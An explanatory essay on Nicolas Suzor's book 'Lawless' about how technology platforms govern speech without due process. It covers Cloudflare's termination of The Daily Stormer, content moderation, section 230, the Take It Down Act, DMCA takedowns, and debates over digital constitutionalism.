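# Nicolas Suzor's "Lawless: The Secret Rules That Govern Our Digital Lives" (2019)

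## What "lawless" means: the Cloudflare decision and the terms of service

In *Lawless: The Secret Rules That Govern Our Digital Lives*, Nicolas Suzor argues that technology companies govern what people can say and see online, but without the limits people expect of anyone who governs. Suzor studies internet regulation and is a professor at the law school and the Digital Media Research Centre at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. Cambridge University Press published the book in July 2019, and Suzor offers a free copy on his website.

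The book has two parts. The first is about how the companies govern, and about the governments and private interests that put pressure on them. In the second, Suzor asks how to limit that power. His answer, which he calls digital constitutionalism, relies on human rights.

The companies in question are intermediaries, which carry, host, index or organize what other people say online. They include internet access providers, search engines, and platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, where users post material and the company sets the rules. Suzor explains in *Lawless* that these companies govern partly through written policies, but also through algorithms that sort what users see and design choices that determine what users can do. The point about design goes back to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that "code is law". Design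 can be more restrictive than a statute, because people can choose to break a statute and take the consequences but can't use a feature that the programmers left out.

Suzor uses "lawless" to mean that these companies make and enforce their rules at their own discretion, with little duty to explain themselves. He does not accuse them of breaking the law, which currently allows them to operate this way.

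### Cloudflare and The Daily Stormer

Suzor opens with a case from August 2017. White supremacists had rallied in Charlottesville, Virginia, where one of the marchers drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, published an article insulting her. GoDaddy, the site's domain name registrar, dropped it, and then so did Google, its next registrar. On August 16, Cloudflare dropped it too.

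Cloudflare handled traffic between the site and its visitors but did not host the site. When someone requests a page from a website that uses Cloudflare, the request reaches Cloudflare's network first. The network filters out hostile traffic and either returns a stored copy of the page or passes the request on to the site's own server. The hostile traffic that matters most here is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which someone directs many machines to request pages at once until the server stops responding. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, recalled that the company used to think it pointless to police content from this position, because a dropped customer's material would stay online and merely become slower and easier to attack.

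By 2017 Prince thought that argument was becoming outdated. Attacks had grown so large that a site that upset anyone would go down unless a very large network protected it, and only a few companies owned one. Cloudflare alone handled about 10% of internet requests. The first demands that it drop The Daily Stormer had come from hackers who wanted to attack the site themselves. Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO* reported that attackers took the site down as soon as Cloudflare's protection ended.

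Prince gave two accounts of his decision. In the public post, he cited Cloudflare's contractual right to terminate any user "at our sole discretion" and wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In an email to staff, which ITPro quoted in *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*, he called the decision arbitrary, attributed it to waking up in a bad mood, and added that nobody should have such power. The two accounts don't quite match, and nobody had the standing to make Prince settle on one. Neither contains a rule that a customer could have looked up beforehand.

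Prince also expected the decision to make it a little harder for Cloudflare to refuse a government that wanted another site taken offline. Since 2013, the company had published a list of things it had never done, including dropping a customer under political pressure.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected within days. In a statement that the Benton Institute excerpted as *Fighting Neo-Nazis and the Future of Free Expression*, the EFF warned that others would soon use the same tactics against people its readers agreed with. Its example was the NAACP, the Black civil-rights organization that fought attempts to suppress its speech in the cases that built modern American free-speech law. Fortune (2017) reported that the EFF was especially worried about registrars and security services, because they often have few competitors and little claim to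 be publishers of their customers' words. The EFF also complained in its newsletter that GoDaddy and Google had followed no process.

Suzor's main concern with Cloudflare's decision is due process. He argues that a company that removes people should follow a fair procedure, so a reader may be delighted that The Daily Stormer went offline and still object to the way it happened. This differs from the objection that no government or company should decide who gets to speak, which is hard to defend because any host that removes spam or threats has already made a decision of that kind.

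Prince himself agreed. He wrote that due process mattered more here than freedom of speech, because strong speech protection is a very American idea, while almost everyone accepts that people should know the rules they live under. But he concluded that companies should leave these decisions to legislators and courts. Suzor doubts that they can step back so easily, given how many such decisions they already make, and wants the companies themselves to accept limits. Cloudflare's next such decision supported his doubt. In August 2019, weeks after the book came out, the company dropped the message board 8chan, and this time Prince justified the decision by appealing to the rule of law in *Terminating Service for 8Chan*.

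### Rule of law, due process and legitimacy

Suzor's argument depends on three terms from political and legal theory. One is the rule of law, the principle that those in power act under known, stable and equally applied rules, and not as they please. Suzor's earlier paper, *Digital constitutionalism* (2016), turned this principle into a test for platforms. They should govern consensually and transparently, keep their rules reasonably stable, apply them equally, enforce them fairly, and respect substantive human rights. Suzor includes human rights although legal theorists disagree about whether they belong in the rule of law, since a ruler could in principle apply cruel rules with perfect consistency.

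Due process is fair procedure for the person affected by a decision: notice of the decision, reasons for it, a hearing, and an appeal to someone impartial. Prince meant only that people can know the rules and that decisions are public and not arbitrary. His own decision was public but, by his own description, arbitrary.

Legitimacy is the accepted right of those in power to govern as they do. Suzor derives it from the consent of the governed and thinks no single definition will serve, because what people are entitled to expect depends on who is governing and how. He thinks it would be disastrous to hold Facebook to the standard of a state, which has police and prisons and can levy taxes. This makes legitimacy an unreliable standard for judging a company, because if it rests on what people accept, users who stopped minding arbitrary decisions would make those decisions legitimate. The values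 of the rule of law give the argument a more stable standard, since one can check whether a company gave reasons without knowing what its users think.

### What the contracts allow

A user who wants to challenge a removal starts with the terms of service, the contract that every user accepts. The Daily Stormer's owners would have had little chance of success under theirs, because both GoDaddy and Google had acted within their contractual rights. An analysis in the legal commentary site Verdict (2017) pointed out that GoDaddy's terms let the company alone determine what counted as encouraging hate crimes, so the site's publisher would have gained nothing by showing that he had encouraged none. Google's terms did not directly ban hate speech, but they let Google end a registration for breach of its policies, and a separate policy document prohibited hate speech.

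These contracts are typical. For *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor read the terms of fifteen of the largest English-language social media platforms to see how well they protected users' interest in due process. All fifteen gave the platform's owner broad, unfettered discretion. He compares such contracts to constitutions because both grant powers, but a constitution also limits those powers.

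The First Amendment doesn't protect an American user from a company's decisions, because it restrains only government. A private company can shut down a website for its opinions as a business decision, though a public official who did so would have to answer to a court. Legislation mostly helps the company. A federal statute known as section 230 protects intermediaries from many lawsuits over what they carry and what they take down.

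The only remedy left is to go elsewhere. Suzor writes that for years this was enough to justify the arrangement. The reasoning was that customers had chosen a service in a competitive market and so had consented to its rules, however vague or erratically enforced. In the same way, a restaurant can have a silly dress code because customers can eat somewhere else.

Suzor replies that social media differ from restaurants because a service is worth more to each user when more people are on it (network effects). Someone who leaves Facebook over its rules loses touch with everyone who stays, and a rival with better rules has little to offer until those people move as well. Users would have to move together, which is hard to arrange, so staying on Facebook is weak evidence that they consent to its rules.

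The reply applies better to platforms than to Cloudflare. A website gains little from other websites using the same security company. It needs a company with enough capacity, and Prince and the EFF both said that few firms have it. The two problems have different causes, but the difference may not matter to a customer who has no alternative.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once tried to get users' consent to its terms of service by letting them vote. In February 2009, after users protested against new terms, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote a post calling the terms "the governing document for how the service is used by everyone" (quoted in FindLaw, 2009), which is very close to Suzor's own description. The same month, Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment and then vote on a new Statement of Rights and Responsibilities. Later changes would also go to a vote if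 they drew enough comments, but the company would still make decisions about products. A vote would bind Facebook only if more than 30% of active users took part.

Neither of the votes that followed reached that threshold. In June 2012, 342,632 people voted and about 87% of them wanted to keep the existing policies, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook had more than 900 million users, so it treated the result as advice and made its changes anyway. In December it held another vote, on a package that included the abolition of voting. *Our Site Governance Vote*, by Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage (2012), gave the final count as 668,872 voters, of whom 589,141, or 88%, wanted to keep the old rules. Facebook still adopted the package, because 30% of its users was by then around 300 million people (DW, *Facebook in the firing line*,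 2012), roughly 450 times the number who voted.

Schrage had a case. He noted that fewer than one in a hundred users responded, even though the company had emailed them and put notices in their news feeds. Such a small, self-selected group is a poor guide to what a billion people want. He thought the comment period had been more useful than the vote, since comments from users and talks with regulators had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies.

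But the low turnout doesn't show that the other users approved, either. It shows at most that they didn't vote on a long legal document in the one week they had. For Suzor's argument, the turnout matters less than who held power throughout. Facebook wrote the voting rule, set a threshold that no vote came near, and then used the same procedure to end user voting, which users had no way to stop.

### Celeste Liddle's suspensions

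The discretion in the contracts affects ordinary users through content moderation, when platforms decide which posts and accounts stay up. In March 2016 Celeste Liddle, a trade unionist and writer from the Arrernte, an Aboriginal people of central Australia, argued in an International Women's Day speech in Melbourne that the public celebrates some women's nudity and shames Aboriginal women for theirs. The Australian news site New Matilda published the speech with a photograph of two women from the community of Ampilatwatja, bare-breasted and painted for a ceremony. As New Matilda reported in *Kim Kardashian vs Aboriginal Culture* (2016), Facebook removed the article from the site's page and banned Liddle for 24 hours. She understood that Facebook had treated her as a repeat offender because she had shared images of ceremonial dancing before.

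She started a petition, and Facebook suspended her again, this time for three days, according to New Matilda's *Facebook Re-Re-Suspends Black Feminist, Writer For 'Offensive' Images Of Aboriginal Ceremony*. A year later, New Matilda's *It's Official* (2017) reported a total of seven bans in a month.

Facebook did publish its rule on nudity. The notice it sent New Matilda also mentioned an exception for material with an educational, humorous or satirical purpose. Techdirt, in *Facebook Suspends Account For Showing Topless Aboriginal Women*, read this as an exception the article might have claimed, had Facebook given the publisher any way to claim it. But the notice applied the exception to "digitally created content", which may not include photographs, and users had no way to find out whether it did. Moderators worked from much more detailed internal guidelines, which Facebook did not publish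 until April 2018. Liddle therefore could not look up how a moderator was supposed to treat a ceremony, or how many removals would lead to a longer ban.

Enforcement was uneven as well. That same week, Esquire promoted on Facebook a picture of the television celebrity Kim Kardashian, naked and partly covered in white paint, and it stayed up. The paint covered her nipples, so a moderator could have consistently applied a rule against visible nipples by allowing this picture and removing the other. Liddle's petition, *Facebook: Aboriginal women practicing culture are not offensive* (2016), contains stronger evidence. She described how, the year before, a group of hostile users had repeatedly reported her posts of a television trailer to get her page shut down. When moderators act on complaints, they enforce a rule most heavily against people who have enemies.

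Facebook replied that some of its worldwide audience might find nudity offensive, and that its teams needed policies they could apply "uniformly and easily", even if these were sometimes blunter than the company would like. It suggested that people share the speech without the photograph. Uniformity is a rule-of-law value, so Facebook's defense is more serious than it may sound. It answers a charge of favoritism, but not Liddle's complaint that the rule treated a ceremony as indecent and that she had nobody impartial to put this to.

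## Abuse, intimate images and copyright: who gets content removed

Unlike Celeste Liddle, who wanted Facebook to leave her posts up, many users can't get platforms to take content down. In the middle chapters of *Lawless*, Suzor covers harassment, intimate images published without the subject's consent, and copyright infringement. Some complainants get material removed far more easily than others, and the difference has little to do with how much harm the material does. For years, a record company could get a home video taken down over a few seconds of music more easily than a woman could get naked pictures taken down after a former partner posted them.

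### Harassment and the report button

In 2017 Amnesty International commissioned a survey of women aged 18 to 55 in eight countries: Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that 23% had experienced abuse or harassment online, and that 41% of those, or about 9% of all respondents, had feared for their physical safety at least once. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as abuse, so the 23% covers a wide range of experiences, but the answer about safety is harder to dismiss as oversensitivity. About a third of the women who had experienced abuse on social media had stopped posting their opinions on certain subjects.

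Platforms usually offer these women a report button. The user flags a post, and a moderator or software checks it against the rules. This works reasonably well for explicit threats but badly when the harm depends on context outside the post. For example, a picture of a front door looks harmless to a moderator, but not to a woman who has moved house to get away from the man who sent it.

Mass attacks cause a similar problem. If a thousand people each send someone one insulting message, perhaps no single message breaks a rule and no sender has done enough to be suspended. The target still has to report them one at a time. Women, Action and the Media, an American campaign group, saw some of these problems when it collected harassment reports for Twitter over three weeks in November 2014. It passed 161 reports to Twitter, which acted on 55% of them. In its report the following year, the group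 described harassers who posted abuse and quickly deleted it, leaving the target with a screenshot that Twitter would not accept as evidence.

Abusers can also use the report button, as Liddle's opponents did. In a bigger case in 2014, Facebook suspended the accounts of drag performers for not using their everyday names. Chris Cox, then its chief product officer, apologized that October and explained that one person had reported several hundred accounts as fake. Facebook was receiving several hundred thousand such reports a week, and its staff missed the pattern because they looked at each report separately. Moderators miss mass attacks for much the same reason.

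Women, Action and the Media had more success when it put pressure on advertisers instead of relying on reports. In May 2013, together with the Everyday Sexism Project and the writer Soraya Chemaly, it published an open letter about Facebook pages that joked about rape and beating women. Users had reported such pages and often learned that they broke no rule. The campaigners took screenshots of advertisements beside this material and asked the advertisers whether they were happy with the placement. More than a dozen companies, including Nissan's British arm, suspended their advertising. Within about a week, Facebook admitted that its systems for handling hate speech had not worked well enough, and promised to revise its guidelines and retrain its moderators with advice from women's groups.

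Suzor argues that a platform cannot be neutral in a dispute like this, and he is right on the facts. Facebook already chose what to remove, what to recommend and what to sell advertising against. Not acting on abuse was also a choice, and it favored the people who were driving others into silence. That doesn't mean a company should judge which ideas are acceptable, and Suzor also worries about giving it that job.

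A platform can avoid some of these judgments by writing rules about conduct. A ban on contacting someone who has blocked you applies whatever the politics of the message, and so does a limit on coordinated pile-ons. Such rules would help many of the women in Amnesty's survey, but they would have done little about the 2013 pages, most of which weren't aimed at a particular person. To remove those, Facebook had to decide that a joke about rape was unacceptable, which it did because advertisers were leaving. The EFF's warning about The Daily Stormer applies here too, because any group of campaigners can put pressure on advertisers. If platforms can't be neutral, they can't use neutrality as an excuse to avoid responsibility, but this gives them little help in deciding what to prohibit.

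### Section 230 and its exceptions

An American who can't persuade a platform to remove abuse will usually get no further in court. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Neither clause requires the service to be neutral or to respond to complaints.

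In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL, then a leading online service, for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The posts gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. He had nothing to do with them, but he received death threats. AOL was slow to remove the posts, and new ones appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the posts.

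Suzor treats section 230 as a very broad immunity. He is right about the claims that a harassed person would normally bring, such as defamation or invasion of privacy under state law. But section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims over sex trafficking. It also covers only content that somebody else provided, so a site that helps to create unlawful material can lose its protection.

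The case of Is Anyone Up? shows both the immunity and its limits. Hunter Moore ran the site from 2010 to 2012. He published naked pictures that people sent him, often of former partners, next to the subject's name and social media profile. Because other people supplied the pictures, section 230 gave Moore a strong defense against anyone who sued him for publishing them. But Moore had also paid a man to break into email accounts and steal pictures, and in 2015 he pleaded guilty to federal charges of computer hacking and identity theft. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Prosecutors could not have brought those charges over the pictures that former partners sent in.

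The exception for intellectual property offered another way around section 230. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman who had photographed herself could demand that the picture be removed. She could not if her boyfriend had taken it, even though who took the picture has nothing to do with the harm.

### The removal forms

At the end of August 2014, people began posting hundreds of private pictures of actresses and other famous women, which hackers had stolen from online accounts. Reddit, a discussion site, let its users share the pictures for about a week before closing the main forum where they were posted. In February 2015 it announced a ban on sexual images posted without the subject's consent, and Twitter adopted one in March. Google announced in June that it would remove such images from its search results on request, and Microsoft did the same for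 its search engine, Bing, in July. Both companies set up online forms for these requests.

Section 230 still protected all the companies, so they had other reasons for adopting the rule. The victims were now famous and had lawyers, one of whom threatened to sue Google for $100 million over copyright. Campaigners had spent years making the same demand for women who weren't famous. The rule was also fairly easy to adopt, because removing a naked picture that the subject never agreed to publish doesn't require a company to judge anyone's ideas. Google explained that its search results should reflect the whole web, but that it already made narrow exceptions for things like bank account numbers and signatures.

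The forms also helped ordinary people. But because companies offered this remedy voluntarily, they could set its terms, and a woman whose request they refused had nowhere to appeal. Removing a picture from search results also left it on the original site, where anyone with the address could still find it.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent. This covers both authentic and synthetic images (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026).

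Platforms had a further year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to offer people a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The duty applies broadly to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for what users post. It also covers any site whose regular business is publishing such images, so a new Is Anyone Up? would have to act on valid requests from the women in its pictures. Search engines fit the definition poorly, and their removal request forms may well remain voluntary.

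So far the FTC has mostly enforced the law by sending letters. On May 11, 2026, it reminded major platforms of their obligations, as the National Law Review reported. It later warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into nude images. According to the FTC, these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. The FTC wrote that it had "reason to believe" each company was breaking the law and had found "potential violations", which is not a formal finding. In September, the agency was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Federal prosecutors seem to have moved faster in using the law's criminal provisions. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relayed a report that prosecutors had found the law useful, though the same report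 raised serious questions about the cases.

The Act greatly helps the person in the picture, but she can't use it to sue a platform that ignores her request. She has to complain to the FTC and hope that it acts. The person who posted the picture has less recourse, because the Act gives them no right to notice or to a reply. A request needs only a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement of good faith, and the Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful. The EFF and other critics warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful material, and a platform with 48 hours to decide has a strong incentive to remove material before checking the request properly. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggested that platforms give each request a tracking number, which would help the person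 asking for removal but not the person who might want to contest it.

### Notice and takedown

Copyright owners have had a legal right to something similar since 1998. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects hosts and search engines from liability for what their users do, an arrangement known as a safe harbor. Unlike the protection in section 230, this one has conditions. The main one is notice and takedown, which means an intermediary that receives a proper complaint must remove the material or risk a lawsuit.

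A copyright owner or its agent sends a host such as YouTube a notice that identifies the work and the allegedly infringing material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. The host promptly removes the material and tells the user who posted it. That user can reply with a counter-notice, which must include a name and address, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and an agreement to accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

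On paper, this is much better than anything available to Liddle. The user gets notice, a chance to answer and, if the complainant persists, a judge. But the two sides take very different risks. The complainant swears under penalty of perjury only that it has authority to act for the copyright owner, not that anyone has infringed. The user swears that the removal was wrong and gives a home address to an opponent with lawyers. Even a user who does everything correctly loses the material for at least two weeks, and a news report or campaign video may be useless by then. Website owners have even less protection when a search engine removes links to their sites, because the counter-notice provisions cover material that a host stores for a user, not links in search results.

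### Content ID and the dancing baby

YouTube went further than the DMCA, which does not require platforms to look for infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. In 2007, encouraged partly by a $1 billion lawsuit that the media company Viacom filed that year, YouTube introduced Content ID. Copyright owners give YouTube copies of their songs and films, and software turns each copy into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the videos that users upload. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, take the advertising revenue or just collect viewing figures.

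An uploader can dispute a match, but the dispute goes to the company that made the claim. If that company rejects it, the uploader can appeal, and the company can then send a formal DMCA notice. The statutory process starts only with that notice. YouTube reported more than 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of the disputes. The low dispute rate may mean that the software is very accurate, or that most people don't think fighting a record company over a holiday video is worth the trouble. YouTube's figures aren't enough to tell which.

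In February 2007, Stephanie Lenz filmed her baby son bouncing around the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy" and put the 29-second video on YouTube. Universal Music sent a takedown notice that June. Lenz sent counter-notices, and YouTube restored the video after about six weeks. With the EFF's help, she then sued Universal under a part of the DMCA that penalizes anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing.

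Her argument rested on fair use, the American rule that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. Software can recognize the song and measure how many seconds of it play, but it can't determine that the video is about a baby or that watching it is no substitute for buying the record.

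In Lenz's case, though, a Universal employee did by hand roughly what a matching program does. He searched YouTube for Prince's songs and checked whether each video used one prominently, but did not consider fair use. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. This makes it very hard to punish a careless complainant. The parties settled in 2018 without a trial.

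### How many notices are wrong

Suzor writes that Google receives about 70 million removal requests a month and that copyright owners send millions of faulty notices every week. The error rates come from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), for which Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined requests from six months in 2013, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In their sample of 1,826 requests, 4.2% plainly named the wrong material, because the link did not lead to the work in the complaint, and about 28% were of doubtful validity.

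A month has about 4.35 weeks, so 70 million requests a month is about 16 million a week. If the 2013 rates still applied, the weekly figures would be:

- plain mismatches: 4.2% of 16 million, or about 0.7 million
- doubtful requests: 28% of 16 million, or about 4.5 million

"Millions" is therefore correct only if doubtful requests count as faulty, and many of them may be valid. The researchers put a request in this group if, for example, it didn't identify the work properly or the use might have been fair. But a badly written complaint can still be about a pirated film, and a court might decide that a possible fair use wasn't fair. The evidence supports several hundred thousand clear mistakes a week, plus a few million requests that someone should check. Google also counts links rather than notices, and one notice can list thousands of links, so the number of faulty notices is smaller still.

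Several hundred thousand mistakes a week is still a lot for a system that relies on the people affected to complain. The volume has also grown, and by late 2024 Google's own running total had passed ten billion links.

The law largely explains why platforms do too much about copyright and too little about abuse. A host that ignores a valid copyright notice can face damages of up to $150,000 for a single work, while one that wrongly removes a video of a baby will probably owe nothing. Section 230 removed most of the legal risk of leaving abuse up, and the Take It Down Act has changed that only for intimate images. A woman who has received a hundred insulting messages wants them removed, and a mother whose home video was taken down wants it restored, but neither can expect the platform to have someone impartial review the whole case.

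## The proposed remedy and its critics

In the second part of *Lawless*, Suzor uses Magna Carta as a model for limiting the power of technology companies. Rebel barons who had taken London made King John of England agree to the charter in June 1215. It promised, among other things, that the king would not imprison a free man or seize his property except by the lawful judgment of his equals or by the law of the land. Suzor takes from it the idea that rules can bind a ruler, but also that somebody has to force the ruler to accept them, because rulers, he writes in his conclusion, "usually do not give up power voluntarily".

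Later events support him. Within about ten weeks the pope annulled the charter at John's request, and civil war followed. John died the next year, and the regents for his young son reissued the charter to win back the barons. In 1225 the son confirmed it in return for a tax. Magna Carta lasted because later kings kept needing something from the people who wanted it. Facebook needs its users too, but they find it much harder to act together than a few dozen barons did.

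### From private power to constitutional limits

Suzor's argument has four steps:

1. Technology companies govern what people can say and see online.
2. Their decisions affect fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and privacy.
3. Users' choices in a market no longer make this power legitimate.
4. The companies' power therefore needs limits, as a government's does.

The last step doesn't necessarily follow, because someone could agree that users can't easily leave Facebook and conclude that governments should make leaving easier, for example by requiring Facebook to let people on rival services exchange messages with its users. If that worked, the market might justify the companies' rules again.

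Suzor's case is stronger for people who never chose the service. A woman whose former partner posts her picture on a site she doesn't use hasn't accepted its terms of service, so she hasn't consented to its rules. More competition between sites wouldn't help her, because she would have more sites to search for the picture.

The limits on platforms don't have to be the same as those on a state. Suzor points to the difference in power between Facebook and a government, and to the "major bureaucratic cost" of the standards that people expect from governments. YouTube's copyright figures give an idea of how large that cost could be. A ten-minute hearing for each of the 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021 would have taken about 120 million hours, or more than 130,000 people working full-time for those six months. Hearings for only the 3.7 million claims that uploaders disputed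 would have needed about 700 people. More uploaders would presumably dispute claims if they could get a hearing, but platforms could still afford independent appeals, unlike a hearing for every claim.

Holding platforms to the standards that bind governments would also produce results that few users want. The First Amendment stops American governments from banning most hateful speech. If it bound Facebook the same way, the company would probably have had to keep most of the 2013 pages that joked about rape.

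### What Suzor asks of companies, states and everyone else

Suzor wants companies to start by being transparent about individual decisions and how their systems work as a whole. He also wants them to make their rules clearer and justify them better. They should hire human rights lawyers with the authority to review technical features and business practices, and find ways for users to take a real part in making the rules. They should also experiment with independent review and appeals, since any system this large will make mistakes.

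These proposals would have changed Celeste Liddle's case at several points. She could have read the guidelines that the moderators used and found out why the exception for educational material didn't cover a photograph of a ceremony. She could then have appealed to someone outside the team that suspended her. A lawyer reviewing the nudity rule before Facebook adopted it might have asked which cultures it would affect most. An independent reviewer could still have upheld the rule and kept the photograph down, but Liddle would have had an answer to her argument.

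Suzor wants states to pass binding laws, which they need to write carefully. A law that applied the lopsided penalties of copyright takedown to other kinds of speech would encourage companies to remove anything doubtful. Suzor also wants people to resist governments that use concern about the internet to restrict freedom without justification.

These two demands are in tension, since a legislature that can bind Facebook can also make Facebook censor people. The tension is smaller when a law deals with procedure, because requiring companies to give reasons and hear appeals gives a government less control over what people say than setting a deadline for removing "harmful" posts.

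Outsiders have to supply the scrutiny and pressure, so Suzor asks journalists, activists and academic researchers to work together to show how companies govern and who influences them. Researchers need new methods for this, because one user's complaint reveals little about a system that makes millions of decisions across many countries. They also need data, and he wants them to work with companies and governments to get it. This is a weak point in the plan, since the people checking a company would partly depend on it for evidence.

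Suzor had already taken part in one such effort, the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation, which a group of academics and civil-society organizations including the EFF published in May 2018. The group asked companies to publish the numbers of posts they removed and accounts they suspended, to tell each affected user the reason, and to let users appeal to a person who had not made the original decision. The principles had no legal force, but campaigners could use them as a short checklist for any platform.

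Suzor thinks such efforts need permanent organizations behind them. Courts are too slow and cumbersome for everyday moderation, and no existing body can regularly hold companies to account on the necessary scale. He wants new institutions to monitor companies, keep pressure on them and deal with wrongdoing, but admits that "we will have to invent them". This leaves the most important part of the remedy without a design. Someone would have to fund these institutions and give them access to companies' records.

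### Human rights as a standard for companies

Suzor calls human rights "probably the most powerful tool" for making companies govern more legitimately, partly because people in many countries already use the vocabulary of human rights. International human rights law protects speech but recognizes more reasons for restricting it than American law does, including protecting the rights of others.

Human rights treaties bind states and generally place no direct duties on companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, partly fill this gap. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where the local government does not. Both should help people harmed by a company get a remedy. A company is supposed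 to assess how its work might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it publicly.

The law on free expression adds a more specific test. A state may restrict speech only under a clear law, for one of a few recognized purposes, and no more than that purpose requires. Applying this test to Facebook's nudity rule would mean asking what the company was trying to achieve and whether a narrower rule would have achieved it. Facebook's explanation that moderators needed a rule they could apply easily would help justify the rule, but the company would also have to show why moderators couldn't recognize a ceremony.

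Human rights are less helpful when people agree on their wording but disagree about how they apply. Suzor describes them as a "universally agreed-upon set of values", which is truer of the treaties' general language than of any particular dispute. *Against digital constitutionalism* (Terzis, 2024) cites Blayne Haggart and Clara Iglesias Keller's criticism that people acting in good faith may interpret such high-level rights in "radically different ways". In a harassment case, both the person posting and the woman driven offline by the abuse can appeal to freedom of expression. Someone still has to decide between them, and a company can choose the interpretation that suits its business.

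Suzor accepts that human rights are not enough. They "do not enforce themselves", and nobody can take a company to court just for ignoring the UN principles. He expects human rights to give users, companies and governments a common language for arguing about what the limits should be. They can also guide lawmakers who want to turn some of those limits into legal duties.

### Other meanings of digital constitutionalism

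The phrase "digital constitutionalism" comes from Suzor, but other scholars now use it in several different senses. Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, traces it to Suzor's 2010 doctoral thesis on virtual communities. The thesis used the term only four times and defined it as a project to find limits on private power that would encourage innovation and autonomy while protecting participants' interests. Suzor's supervisor, Brian Fitzgerald, had written in 1999 about an "informational constitutionalism" that would grow out of private law, such as contract and competition law. Both wanted to limit the power of companies and paid little attention to states.

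Yilma considers the early version narrow for this reason, and also because Suzor relied heavily on the rule of law. By the time of *Lawless*, Suzor had widened the project to include states and other groups that exercise power online, so an objection to the 2010 thesis may not apply to the 2019 book.

Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance drew attention to state power and led to many new proposals for an "internet bill of rights". Some scholars call these documents "digital constitutionalism". They range from campaigners' declarations to legislation such as Brazil's internet law of 2014. Celeste, in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, points out that many are not binding and treats them as early attempts to translate constitutional principles for a digital society.

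Celeste uses the term "digital constitutionalism" more broadly than Suzor. Golia (2023), in *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, quotes Celeste's definition of it as an "ideology" that aims to protect fundamental rights and balance powers in the digital environment. Celeste separates these ideals from the process of putting them into practice. Suzor is more interested in what a particular company should do when it suspends someone, which makes his version narrower but easier to test.

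### How reviewers received the book

The warmest comments on *Lawless* are endorsements on the publisher's page. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called the book "realistic but optimistic", and Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms at Microsoft Research, called it "cautiously hopeful". The page also has extracts, selected by the publisher, from two independent reviews. In Choice, a review magazine for academic libraries, H. L. Katz recommended the book to general readers and advanced students and described its proposal as "self-imposed constitutionalization". In Law Library Journal, Andrea Alexander recommended it to academic law libraries.

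The most critical review, by Marta Maroni, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Helsinki, appeared in the European Journal of Risk Regulation in November 2020. She thought Suzor discussed transparency quite well but, as Terzis quotes her, warned against "normalising the language of constitutionalism" in a setting that lacks its traditional standards. A constitution normally involves a people who can make and change it, but Facebook's users have no such power and can't vote out Mark Zuckerberg.

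Maroni also borrowed the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi's term "managerialism," which describes a mindset that treats rules as a consistent set of instructions for reaching fixed goals. A company with this mindset could turn due process into a checklist and satisfy every item without reconsidering who should make the rules. Suzor's call for user participation shows that he wants more than a checklist, but it is one of his least developed proposals and the one that Facebook had already tried and abandoned.

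### The objection that the theory is too liberal and state-centered

Golia argues that scholars of digital constitutionalism take too much from the liberal theory of the state. In that theory, political power is the main danger, courts are the main protection, and people are rational individuals who can each defend their own rights. Golia thinks the theory misses harms that nobody intends and no single decision causes.

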